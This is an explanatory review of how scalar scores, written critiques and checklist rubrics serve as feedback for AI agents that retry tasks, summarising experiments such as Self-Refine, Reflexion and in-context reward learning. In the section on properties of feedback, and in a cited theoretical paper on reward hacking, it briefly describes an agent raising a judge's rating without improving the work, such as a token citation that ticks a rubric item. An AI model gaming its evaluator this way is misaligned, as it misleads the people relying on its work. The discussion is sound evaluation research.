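# Scalar scores, written critiques and structured rubrics as feedback for AI agents that retry tasks

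## How retry loops work and what the three forms of feedback are

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps using tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and often some form of memory. Agents often fail at the first attempt. A common remedy is to have a judge evaluate the attempt and give feedback, then let the agent try again. The judge may be a suite of software tests, another program, a person or another language model. For example, a user acts as the judge when they object to a coding agent's work and the agent produces a new version. Feedback usually takes one of three forms: a number (a scalar score), a written comment (a critique), or a verdict on each item of a checklist (a rubric).

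### The loop, step by step

The agent reads the task and makes an attempt, which may be a report, a program or a sequence of actions in a simulated house. The judge evaluates the attempt and either accepts it or produces feedback. The surrounding software then adds some record of the attempt and the feedback to the agent's context, the text that the model reads before it writes, and the agent tries again. The loop ends when the judge accepts an attempt or the allowed attempts run out. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change during the loop, so the agent learns between attempts only by reading what is in its context.

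Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offers developers a loop of this kind. As Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains, the developer writes a rubric, and a separate grader model checks the agent's work against it and reports which criteria failed. The agent then revises its work, for three rounds by default and twenty at most. The grader has its own context, so the agent's reasoning cannot influence it.

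Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, published one complete run. The agent had to write a one-page brief on the economics of public fast chargers for electric cars, and the rubric listed seven items to cover, along with checks on every citation. The first draft met five. It gave no figure for demand charges, a part of a charging station's electricity bill, and it took a charging company's net loss from a news article when the rubric required the company's official filing. The second draft met six. The agent had found a document on the regulator's website, but the grader rejected it because it was a press release attached to a filing. The third draft passed, about thirteen minutes after the start. This single tutorial run shows every part of the mechanism at work, but it isn't evidence of how often such loops succeed.

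### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two systems from 2023 made written feedback between attempts a standard design. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the simpler one, uses a single model with separate prompts for writing a draft, commenting on it and revising it. The revision prompt contains all earlier drafts and comments so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop runs for at most four rounds. The prompts also include sample comments that are "actionable", meaning that they name a change to make, and "specific", meaning that they point to the words or lines at fault. For example, one comment on a slow program identifies its loop over all the numbers up to N as the problem and recommends the formula for their sum.

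In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, an evaluator gives the attempt a score, often just pass or fail. A language model then reads the score and the transcript of the attempt and writes a short lesson, called a reflection, which the agent reads before it tries again. In one example, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a text-based simulation of a house. It picked up the mug, walked to a desk that had no lamp, and issued commands that did nothing. The evaluator marked the attempt only as a failure. In the reflection, the language model wrote that the lamp was on the other desk and that the agent should go there first, and the agent succeeded on its second attempt. Over twelve rounds of retries, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks in this simulation.

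Self-Refine keeps everything from earlier attempts, whereas Reflexion keeps only its latest one to three reflections. Later work found that a wrong lesson can persist in Reflexion's memory as easily as a right one.

### What a retry loop is not

A second attempt can succeed without any feedback, because language models choose their words partly at random. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, set the two cases side by side. Let x be the task, yₜ the attempt number t, fₜ the feedback on it, and π the model's probability distribution over possible outputs. With independent resampling, every attempt comes from the same distribution:

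yₜ ~ π( · | x)

In a retry loop, each attempt also depends on everything that came before:

yₜ ~ π( · | x, y₁, f₁, …, yₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁)

Pass@K is the share of tasks on which at least one of K independent attempts succeeds. Seq@K is the same share for a loop of up to K attempts that stops at the first success. The value of the feedback is the difference between Seq@K and Pass@K, not the improvement from the first attempt to the last. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any independent try. Its chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If a loop with critiques also reached 83% in five attempts, the critiques would have added nothing. Madaan and colleagues made a similar comparison between one refined output and four independent samples from the same model, and human raters still preferred the refined output.

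Reinforcement learning also uses feedback, but its algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey of the field on this difference. For example, a comment between attempts that step 3 contains an error redirects the agent's work on that task without changing the model. Training the model on a judgement that one answer is better than another changes its weights, which affects every later task.

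A training algorithm needs a quantity to increase, and a scalar score provides one. An agent that reads "7/10" in a retry loop has to work out for itself what to do about it. A form of feedback that works well in one setting may therefore work badly in the other, so evidence from one may not apply to the other.

### One failed draft, three forms of feedback

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) defines scalar feedback as a function that takes a task and an output and returns a single number. The simplest case is a pass/fail verdict, where the number is either 0 or 1. The number may rate a whole attempt or one step of it. A critique is free text that describes what is wrong with the attempt and often suggests how to fix it.

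A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge can check one at a time. In the notation of *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), the criteria are c₁ to c_K, and the judge returns a separate verdict v of 0 or 1 on each. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add that the criteria should be explicit, organised and independent of one another. Teachers also speak of a "holistic" rubric, which, as *Autorubric* (2026) notes, yields a single overall score. An agent that receives only this score is getting scalar feedback, even though the judge used a rubric. Other signals include a preference between two attempts and a level of confidence, both listed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

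To compare the three forms of feedback, we can imagine a town council that asks an agent for a two-page report on whether to replace the gas boilers in its schools with heat pumps. A judge checks the first draft against ten yes/no criteria, and the draft fails three of them.

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Recommends a course of action | Yes |
| 2. Gives the installation cost of both systems | Yes |
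| 3. Gives the yearly running cost of both systems | Yes |
| 4. Includes the cost of upgrading the schools' electricity supply | No |
| 5. Reports how heat pumps perform in cold weather | Yes |
| 6. Cites at least one source that argues against the switch | No |
| 7. Names a source for every figure | Yes |
| 8. Every cited source contains the figure attributed to it | No |
| 9. Explains technical terms for a lay reader | Yes |
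| 10. Keeps to two pages | Yes |

The rubric feedback is the whole table, and the scalar score is "7/10". A written critique might read: "The comparison leaves out the cost of upgrading the schools' electricity supply, which makes heat pumps look cheaper than they are. The gas price in the second paragraph does not appear in the source you cite, so find the right source or remove the figure. Add at least one source opposed to the switch, and respond to its argument."

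The agent cannot tell from the score alone whether to look for a missing cost or shorten the text. The critique identifies the second paragraph as the problem but omits the seven things the draft got right, any of which a revision might break. The table lists those seven and shows that a citation is wrong, but doesn't identify which one.

Real rubrics for this kind of work are longer. For *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), human experts wrote 20 to 43 criteria for each of 101 research tasks. Some criteria covered points that the prompt never mentioned but that a well-informed reader would expect, like the electricity supply above. A draft that meets seven criteria in ten is realistic, since the best research agent in the study, tested in late 2025, earned 67.7% of the available credit, counting half marks for criteria it partly met.

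### Form, source and what the judge knows

Two judges can give feedback in the same form but differ in what kind of judge they are and what they know. Pan and colleagues separate the format of feedback from its source, which may be the agent's own model, another trained model, a tool, reference material or a person. A judge may have the correct answer, the grading criteria, or only the task and the attempt.

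In the school heating example, a judge without the ten criteria could write a fluent critique of the draft's style and never mention the electricity supply. This feedback would have the same form as the critique above, but the agent could follow it fully and fail criterion 4 again.

Published studies often change several of these variables at once. Reflexion alone used three different judges. In the household simulation, one version of the judge was a rule that stepped in when the agent kept repeating an action to no effect or took more than thirty actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests. For question answering, the software compared each answer with the correct one. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts such studies by the information behind the feedback and classes the question-answering experiment as unrealistic,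 because an agent in ordinary use has no answer key. Self-Refine gave its judge no outside information. Reflexion's gains on those questions and Self-Refine's gains on its own tasks are therefore not comparable measures of what written feedback can do.

Self-Refine's results in mathematics show how much the judge's knowledge can matter. GPT-4's success rate rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT, judging its own answers, found nothing wrong in 94% of cases. The gains rose above five points when a reliable outside source reported whether the current answer was wrong, although the model still wrote the feedback as text.

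A clean comparison of forms would hold the judge and its knowledge fixed, and give the same ten verdicts to some agents as a number, to others as a list and to others as prose. Yen and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of the judge's knowledge by keeping the form constant and having critics write feedback with and without seeing the grading rubric. They also point out that detailed feedback reveals part of the grading scheme to the agent. The table above, for example, would show an agent what its next draft has to satisfy, whether or not the council would have thought to ask for it.

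### Turning one form into another

Adding up the verdicts in a rubric turns them into a score. *Not All Criteria Matter* uses the formula s = Σ wₖvₖ, where vₖ is the verdict on a criterion, wₖ is a weight for its importance, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the school report scores 0.7. Sharma and colleagues weight each criterion from −5 to 5, with negative values for faults such as factual errors, and divide the total by the sum of the positive weights. If the three failed criteria count 5 each and the other seven count 2 each, the same ten verdicts give 14/29, or 0.48. If the judge passes only reports that meet every essential criterion, the report fails. Nobody can recover the individual verdicts from any of these results.

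To turn a rubric into a critique, a person or model rewrites each "no" as a sentence and usually adds a detail from the draft, such as which paragraph contains the bad citation. Anthropic's grader returns both a verdict on each criterion and an explanation, so its feedback combines a rubric with a critique. A rubric can also be made from the task itself. Chen and colleagues describe a method called TICK, in which a model breaks an instruction into yes/no questions and uses the answers to revise its output.

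In a reflection, the agent explains a failure using information that the failure signal doesn't contain. In the mug example, it got the lamp's position from its own transcript of the failed attempt. The reflection is therefore a guess at the cause. The guess was right in this case, but when it is wrong, the next attempt starts from a false diagnosis that looks exactly like a true one.

Since the forms convert so easily into one another, the choice between them depends on how each works in practice, and three properties matter most. The first is information, or how much the agent can learn from the feedback about what to change. The second is error. A judge can pass bad work, which stops the loop too soon (false acceptance), send good work back (false rejection), or write a critique that blames the wrong thing. The third is openness to gaming, or how easily an agent can raise the judge's rating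 without improving the work. In the school report, citing a source that argues against heat pumps in the final line, without discussing it, would satisfy criterion 6 but tell the council nothing useful.

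## The case for scalar scores

A scalar score holds less information than a critique or a rubric, but its defenders argue that its advantages make up for this. A score is easy to produce. It puts every attempt on the same scale, so the software running the retry loop can rank fifty attempts, keep the best one and stop once the score is high enough. And because a score contains no advice, it can't mislead the agent with a bad suggestion.

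Suppose the judge of the school heating report misreads a source and objects to a correct gas price. A judge writing a critique would tell the agent to remove the figure, and the report would get worse if the agent complied. If the judge gives only a score, the same mistake lowers it from 8 to 7, which is still wrong but gives the agent no particular reason to change the gas price.

Models do write mistaken critiques. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a small network so that no two connected points shared a colour, and then to criticise its own answers. The critiques cited connections that did not exist and often missed connected points that did share a colour. GPT-4 solved 2% of the problems this way, against 16% with a single attempt and no critique. Bad advice was not the only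 cause. In a separate check, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and it would have sent those back even if its only feedback had been "wrong". Detail sometimes helped a great deal when a reliable program wrote the feedback. In a block-stacking task, success rose from 60% when the program said only "wrong" to 87% when it named the first error. The advantage of giving no advice therefore depends on how often the judge's advice is mistaken.

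*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes a bolder claim for numbers. It invokes the reward hypothesis, stated by the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. On this view, a score captures everything essential about what the judge wants. But the hypothesis concerns what a number can express, and an agent retrying a task also needs to learn from that number quickly. A council could in principle put all its preferences about a report into one score, and the agent might still need hundreds of drafts to work them out.

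### In-context reinforcement learning prompting

Song and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn within its context from numbers alone. After each attempt, their software adds the agent's full response and its scores to a record, with the word "Reward" before each number. The next prompt contains the whole record, the task and an instruction. In one version, the instruction alternates between exploring and exploiting. In even rounds the agent must explore by giving a response completely different from all the earlier ones, and in odd rounds it must exploit the earlier attempts to earn a higher score. In the other version, the agent chooses between the two each time. The software doesn't filter out failures or reorder the record, and nobody turns the scores into words.

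The first test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was both agent and judge. After each step, it rated whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, giving 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". In the second test, the agent wrote four-paragraph passages with prescribed closing sentences, and GPT-4.1 scored their coherence from 1 to 10 against a fixed reference text. A different automatic evaluation then compared the finished passages in pairs. In the third test, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was the agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments that awards up to 100 points for completing sub-goals.

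The table compares the method with Self-Refine, Reflexion, a single long chain of reasoning, and best-of-N, which makes N independent attempts and keeps the best. In the Game of 24 and the writing test, the loops ran for 50 attempts.

| Method | Game of 24: puzzles solved | ScienceWorld: best return | Writing: how often the scored record beat this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored record, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 | – |
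| Scored record, agent chooses | 84% | 87 | – |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 | 94% |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 | 86% |
| Long chain of reasoning | 47% | – | 78% |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 | 59% |

### From "this method won" to "numbers beat words"

Song and colleagues present their comparison with Self-Refine and Reflexion as essentially one between scalar and verbal feedback, but the methods differ in other ways too. The scored record contains every earlier attempt and its scores, whereas Reflexion passes on only its recent reflections. Only the agent with the scored record was told to try something completely different. In the Game of 24, Self-Refine's judge also had a different task, which was to write general comments rather than rate whether the remaining numbers could reach 24.

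The agent in the Game of 24 received four scores per attempt, one for each of three steps and one for the answer. In one recorded attempt with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, it added 9 and 10 to make 19, then subtracted 13 to make 6. Both steps scored 3. In the third step it added the remaining 4 and 6 to make 10, and scored 0. Multiplying them would have given 24, so the scores correctly place the mistake in the third step, which a single score for the whole attempt could not have done.

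In ScienceWorld, too, the points are attached to particular actions. The record also includes the simulation's own messages, such as a notice that a command matches no known action, so the agent was reading text about its errors as well as numbers. The writing test did use one number per attempt. There, the method's narrowest win was over Reflexion, at 59%, and its widest was over best-of-N, which used the same scores only to choose among independent attempts. The gain in that test therefore came from more than just keeping the highest-scoring passage.

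The 90% in the Game of 24 is a running maximum, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of the fifty attempts was right. Best-of-N had the same benefit, because Song and colleagues used the true answers to pick out its successes, so the 41-point gap is a fair estimate of what the whole method added to resampling. The 90% figure doesn't mean that the agent's latest answer was right that often, and the success rate in individual rounds rose and fell as the instructions alternated.

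The advantage was less consistent with other models. Song and colleagues also tried four open-weight set-ups on creative writing and two school mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. Of the twelve combinations of set-up and task, the scored record came first in seven and tied for first in three. In the other two, Self-Refine did better. With Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, it solved 83.3% of the AIME problems against 80.0%, a difference of one problem in thirty. With Phi-4, it won 52% of the writing comparisons. Part of the case for scores in these results is that they took less computation to produce, about a thousandth of what the written feedback took in thinking mode.

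Song and colleagues then changed parts of the method to see which mattered. Performance fell when they set every score to zero or kept only the last three attempts. It fell substantially when they removed the scores and told the agent only to make each attempt different. Using the exploit instruction in every round, with real scores, worked about as well as the full method, so the alternation isn't essential. The zero-score test is weaker evidence for the value of scores than it seems, because a zero is itself feedback. An agent that reads a zero beside its best attempt may do worse because the score misleads it, even if true scores would have added little.

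### Whether an agent can find the fault from scores

The usual objection to scores is that a number doesn't identify what went wrong. *STRIDE* (2026) argues that a chain of reasoning can go wrong in many ways but a score varies along only one dimension, so quite different errors receive the same score. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which studies training that changes a model's weights, calls the single score an "information bottleneck" and also uses error messages and failed tests as feedback. In the school heating example, 120 different sets of three failed criteria would all produce a score of 7/10.

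An agent can find a fault by comparing scores across drafts. If one draft scores 7 and the next scores 8 after adding only the cost of upgrading the electricity supply, the agent has found a fault that nobody named. This works only if the agent varies its drafts deliberately. When it changes five things and the score stays at 7, an improvement and a new mistake may have cancelled out. Finding a fault this way also takes more attempts than reading about it in a critique.

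Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, give a mathematical account of such learning for an agent that chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options. In the simplest case of their rule, the agent's preference for option a after t rounds is

s(a) = ηₜ Σ (r − λ)

The sum covers the earlier rounds in which the agent chose a, and r is the score it received each time. Each score above the constant λ makes the agent more likely to choose a again, each score below λ makes it less likely, and ηₜ controls how strongly the agent reacts. Yu and colleagues prove that a single simplified layer of the kind of network used in language models can carry out their rule exactly, after enough training on examples of it. A network can therefore learn from scores in its context, but whether ordinary language models do so has to be tested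 empirically.

Song and colleagues' best evidence for scalar scores comes from a test in which the agent could not already know the answer. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to reproduce the abstracts. The score measured how much of the real abstract's wording each attempt recovered. With a record of its past attempts and their scores, the agent reached 0.59 over 200 rounds, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. Self-Refine was not given the score, so its result is little evidence about written feedback from an informed judge. The measure also doesn't penalise extra text, so longer abstracts could account for some of the rise. Even so, the agent kept improving long after the other methods had levelled off.

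A year later, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the scores more directly in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. Like Song and colleagues, they kept a record of past attempts in the context, but they varied the scores. Some agents were given the true scores, some were given reversed scores that marked the best attempts as the worst, some were given random scores and some were given none. The tasks were ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, and the main agent was Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open-weight model.

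All four versions did better than fresh attempts with no record. Reversed scores did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems, but replacing the true scores with random ones or removing them made no significant difference on any task. In a further test with six models and a fixed set of past attempts, only 14 of 360 model-problem pairs showed a gain that depended on correct scores. Most of the benefit came from seeing earlier attempts at the same task. Reflexion, which had trailed by 14 points in Song and colleagues' ScienceWorld results, did about as well here as the record with true scores.

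Kwon and colleagues then measured how often the agent repeated its earlier attempts. When Qwen-3.5-9B saw only the problem, 16% of its programs matched one of ten stored attempts by coincidence. When it saw those attempts without scores, 34% did. Adding the true scores lowered the rate only to about 31%, and marking every attempt as a failure lowered it to about 27%. When told to try a different direction, the agent still repeated attempts 30% of the time. Under Yu and colleagues' rule, a low score should make the agent avoid an attempt, but in this experiment, showing it a failed program made it more likely to write that program again. Replacing the stored programs with a written summary of what had gone wrong lowered the rate to 12%.

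These findings seriously weaken the claim that agents learn from scores in context, but they don't disprove it. On ScienceWorld, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of true scores over no scores ran from −7 to +11 points, so a useful effect is still possible. The programming prompts asked for code alone. Scores mattered more when the agent first wrote a short thought about the record. It then repeated its best attempt 5.7% of the time and its worst 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. Labels such as "partial failure" also had more influence than numbers, since reversing the labels hurt performance on ScienceWorld and reversing the numbers had made no clear difference. A stronger agent that reasons about its scores might therefore learn more from them. Kwon and colleagues tested no model above 100 billion parameters, and neither their study nor Song and colleagues'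 used a frontier model of late 2026.

In both studies, models were sensitive to the scores. Song and colleagues randomly changed the scores in Qwen3-32B's context and examined 2,048 of its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text the model draws on. Attention varied with the score in 29% of them, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

### Scores as a tool for the software

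A score can also improve a retry loop when the agent learns nothing from it, because the surrounding software can use it to decide when to stop and what to put in the context. In the Game of 24, Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 36% of puzzles when a reliable program reported only that an answer was wrong, and 38% when the program also reported the value of GPT-4's expression. When GPT-4 instead got the same prompt each time, with no feedback, it solved 28% within 15 tries and 42% within 25, provided the program picked out the correct answer. The extra tries were practical because prompts without a history are much shorter.

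*GraphInstruct* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o-mini on generating networks that meet given constraints. Over three rounds, a pass/fail check raised the quality score from 0.749 to 0.795, which was three-quarters of the total gain from feedback. Two further levels of detail about the errors added 0.008 each. Some of the gain from the check may have come from leaving correct answers unchanged.

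Choosing which attempts the agent sees can matter even more than showing it their scores. In Yu and colleagues' practical method, the agent gives several answers to a mathematics problem, and each answer scores 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. The software then picks the summarised answer that leaves the agent least uncertain about its next answer, and adds it to the record with its score. On the 2024 AIME problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 11% to 30%. Without the scores in the record, accuracy was 19%, so the agent benefited from reading them. Without the selection step, accuracy was about 6% whether or not the record included scores, which is lower than with no record at all.

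Selection also limits the length of the record, while Song and colleagues' method lets it grow until the context is full. In *TR-ICRL*, Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a growing record of practice questions with pass/fail verdicts and written feedback, and found that performance declined in the later rounds. On one mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-8B was less accurate after six and ten rounds than before the first.

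## The case for written critiques

The main argument for written critiques is that the judge has usually found the fault already, so writing it down takes little extra work and saves the agent from having to search for it. To give the school heating report 7/10, for example, a judge has to find the draft's three faults. A critique passes on these findings, which the score leaves out.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI systems exploit the measures used to evaluate them, describes mathematically what a single score loses. If the quality of an attempt has N dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, a judge that outputs one number controls only 1/N of that quality, however sophisticated its underlying model. Comparing scores across drafts can recover some of the rest, but this requires extra attempts.

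A critique can locate a fault, explain it and propose a repair. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of locating and explaining separately. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had solved logic puzzles incorrectly. GPT-5.2, which had the correct solutions, wrote critiques that quoted each faulty sentence and explained why it was wrong. Placing the full critique in the small model's context lowered the probability of the words it had written just after its first error by 0.62 standard deviations, relative to error-free parts of the solution. The explanation alone lowered it by 0.47 and the quotation alone by 0.16. When a larger model, Qwen3-8B, read the critiques, the quotation alone made the mistaken words slightly more likely. An agent that knows where a fault is may therefore still repeat it if nobody explains it, although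 the experiment measured probabilities and not finished revisions.

### Directional and non-directional feedback

*The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes feedback that indicates which way to change something from feedback that doesn't. A customer who says the coffee is too hot gives directional feedback, because it shows that the next cup should be cooler, though not by how much. A customer who says only that the temperature is wrong gives non-directional feedback. It rules out the roast and the sweetness as the problem, which a score of 4/10 would not, but it doesn't show whether the next cup should be hotter or cooler.

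To test the difference, Nie and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find the lowest point of a function without seeing its formula. One of the four functions was Booth's function:

J = (x₁ + 2x₂ − 7)² + (2x₁ + x₂ − 5)²

The function J has a minimum of 0 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Suppose the model guesses 0 for both variables. The score is J = 74, which alone doesn't indicate how to change the guess. The non-directional feedback in the experiment named the variable to change, which here would be x₂ because J is slightly steeper in that direction. The directional feedback gave the slopes, from which the model could tell that it should increase both variables.

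The models had ten guesses per trial. With only a record of past guesses and their values, GPT-4 moved gradually downhill, while GPT-3.5 often failed to find the lowest point. Both did better with feedback based on the true slopes, and their final guesses came about as close to the lowest point as those of gradient descent, a standard algorithm that follows the slopes. Nie and colleagues also had a model read the record and write its own advice on how to change the input. This advice helped more than the record alone but less than the true slopes, so a model can work out some of the direction from scores when prompted.

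The directional feedback in this experiment was a pair of numbers, so the result favours direction over magnitude alone, whether the direction comes in words or numbers. Nobody can calculate a slope for a report or a program, and a sentence is the natural way to give a direction.

Nie and colleagues also tested their method on poems. One model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a second model, which had to write poems with 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables in every line. Directional feedback gave the syllable count of each line and said whether to add or remove syllables, whereas non-directional feedback gave only the number of faulty lines. The poems improved on all four tasks. But the software kept new instructions only if they scored at least as well as the old ones, and the published comparison is with Reflexion, which had no such safeguard, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement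 came from the directional feedback.

### What a user's comment adds

Newer evidence comes from the short comments people make when a chatbot gets something wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 such comments from real conversations and had two models revise the disputed answers, with and without the comment. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint. The comment raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for the larger reviser, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

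These figures probably overstate how much the comments helped. The judge graded both revisions against the comment, but only one came from a model that had seen the comment. Human judgments also agreed only weakly with the judge's on this data (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

A more controlled experiment gave similar results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. It reversed a cause and its effect, removed an essential detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a logical condition. For example, it changed a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only inactive ones. Each answer had four versions, which gave 2,000 test cases with known errors. The judge agreed well with human checks (a kappa of 0.81). Gemini 3 Flash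 also wrote three simulated user comments for each error, each giving more help than the last. The table shows how often each model repaired the error. The two middle rows come from a subset of 400 cases.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong with it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
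| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, about a third of the total gain came from being told that the answer was wrong. Qwen3-8B gained most from the last step, when the feedback went from diagnosing the error to giving a repair. Repair comments often contained the solution, such as the correct comparison sign for a line of code, so the model only had to apply it. A judge can write such comments only if it has the solution.

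Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two revisions was better overall. On the real conversations, it chose the one written without the user's comment more often, by 55% to 33% for Gemini 3 Flash and by 52% to 35% for Qwen3-8B. They attribute this to the judge favoring style, because revisions made without feedback changed tone and formatting more and content less. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because the measure of success was unreliable on real conversations. The results on planted errors are less ambiguous. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge picked it 81% of the time for Qwen3-8B but only 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers who rely on such a judge could wrongly conclude that useful comments had no value.

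### Whether stronger models need critiques less

On the planted errors, a full comment raised the success rate by 9 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 32 for Qwen3-8B. Gemini, the stronger model, gained less because it had fewer failures left to fix, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that critiques will matter less as models improve. The comment cut Gemini's failure rate by 68%, from 13.7% to 4.4%, and Qwen's by 62%. On the real conversations, the reductions were 63% for Gemini and 36% for Qwen.

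If this pattern holds for newer models, it makes sense to critique only the drafts that fail a quicker check. The critic also needs to know things the agent can't find by itself. A strong agent can find the bad gas price in the heating report by rereading its sources, but it can't learn from them that the council wants to hear from opponents of the switch. A person who knows the council can tell it that in one sentence. Both revisers in the study were well behind the best models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether the pattern continues.

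### Whether "try again" would do as well

If a third of the gain comes from being told "wrong", the content of a critique may matter little. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), models were trained to solve problems over several turns, and the only feedback after a wrong answer was a phrase such as "Let's try again". This raised their accuracy over several turns by up to 14%. The result supports simple feedback, but it doesn't show that models can retry without anyone judging their answers, because the phrase appeared only after wrong answers and so amounted to a pass/fail verdict.

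Extra detail in feedback can even make results worse. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) found that simple test feedback, such as pass or fail, worked best for most models. When given more detail, the models wrote programs that closely resembled their previous attempts, which works for fixing a small bug but not a mistaken approach. Stechly and colleagues found that more feedback from a reliable program lowered GPT-4's success in two of their three kinds of task.

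In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested the content of critiques more directly, again by training. Their method trains a model to correct its own flawed answer, given the problem and a stronger model's critique. At test time the model is given only the problem. For about 10,000 problems, they kept the flawed and corrected answers the same and changed only the critique. The three versions used the relevant critique, a real critique of an answer to an unrelated problem, and a fixed sentence saying that the answer was incorrect and asking for a corrected solution. The table shows accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, averaged over three training runs.

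| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 85.5% |
| From an unrelated problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 85.6% |
| Generic | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% | 85.7% |

Relevant critiques did best on the three sets of competition problems. On GSM8K, a set of easier school word problems, the content of the critiques made no difference. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues explain that the model already scored 85.3% there before training, which left little room for improvement. The advantage of relevant over generic critiques was small, about two of the 40 problems on AMC23 and one of the 30 on AIME. On MATH-500, where the model started at 50.6%, generic critiques also produced most of the improvement. The largest effect in the table is the damage from irrelevant critiques, which left the model below its original 22.5% on AMC23.

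A second training study found a similar split. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model reads a larger model's critique and the correct answer, rewrites the rest of a wrong solution, and then trains on the rewrite. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 54.6% with this feedback, 53.1% with generic feedback and 50.1% under ordinary training without rewrites. Generic feedback therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain. But the generic version still had some of the benefit of a critique, because the software used the critic's findings to decide where the rewrite should begin.

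Maniparambil and colleagues made the comparison without changing any weights. They took 55 wrong solutions by Olmo-3-32B-Think to 39 hard mathematics problems and had the model resume each solution partway through. In one version, the model saw only an instruction to correct its reasoning. In the other, it saw a critique and resumed from the first sentence the critique had flagged. On the 19 problems that the model had never solved in eight tries, 4.3% of continuations succeeded with the instruction and 9.3% with the critique. Across all 39 problems, 10.9% and 13.4% succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the gain may have come from resuming at a better place.

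So the objection is partly right. Much of the benefit of a critique comes from the agent trying again and knowing that its first attempt failed. The critique's content seems to matter most on problems that the agent can't solve just by trying again, which are the ones where it most needs help.

### The problem of circularity

In Maniparambil and colleagues' retry experiment, Olmo wrote its own critiques with access to the correct solutions, which an agent in ordinary use doesn't have. When the agent's own model writes the critique without them, it adds no new knowledge and is likely to overlook the same things the agent did. Tayal and colleagues call this circularity and consider it the primary challenge for self-critique.

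Don-Yehiya and colleagues found evidence of such shared blind spots. They showed Gemini 3 Flash pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, one with the planted error repaired and one without. Gemini chose the repaired version 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, but 72% of the time when it had needed the user's comment to fix it. The overlap is only partial, since 72% is still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

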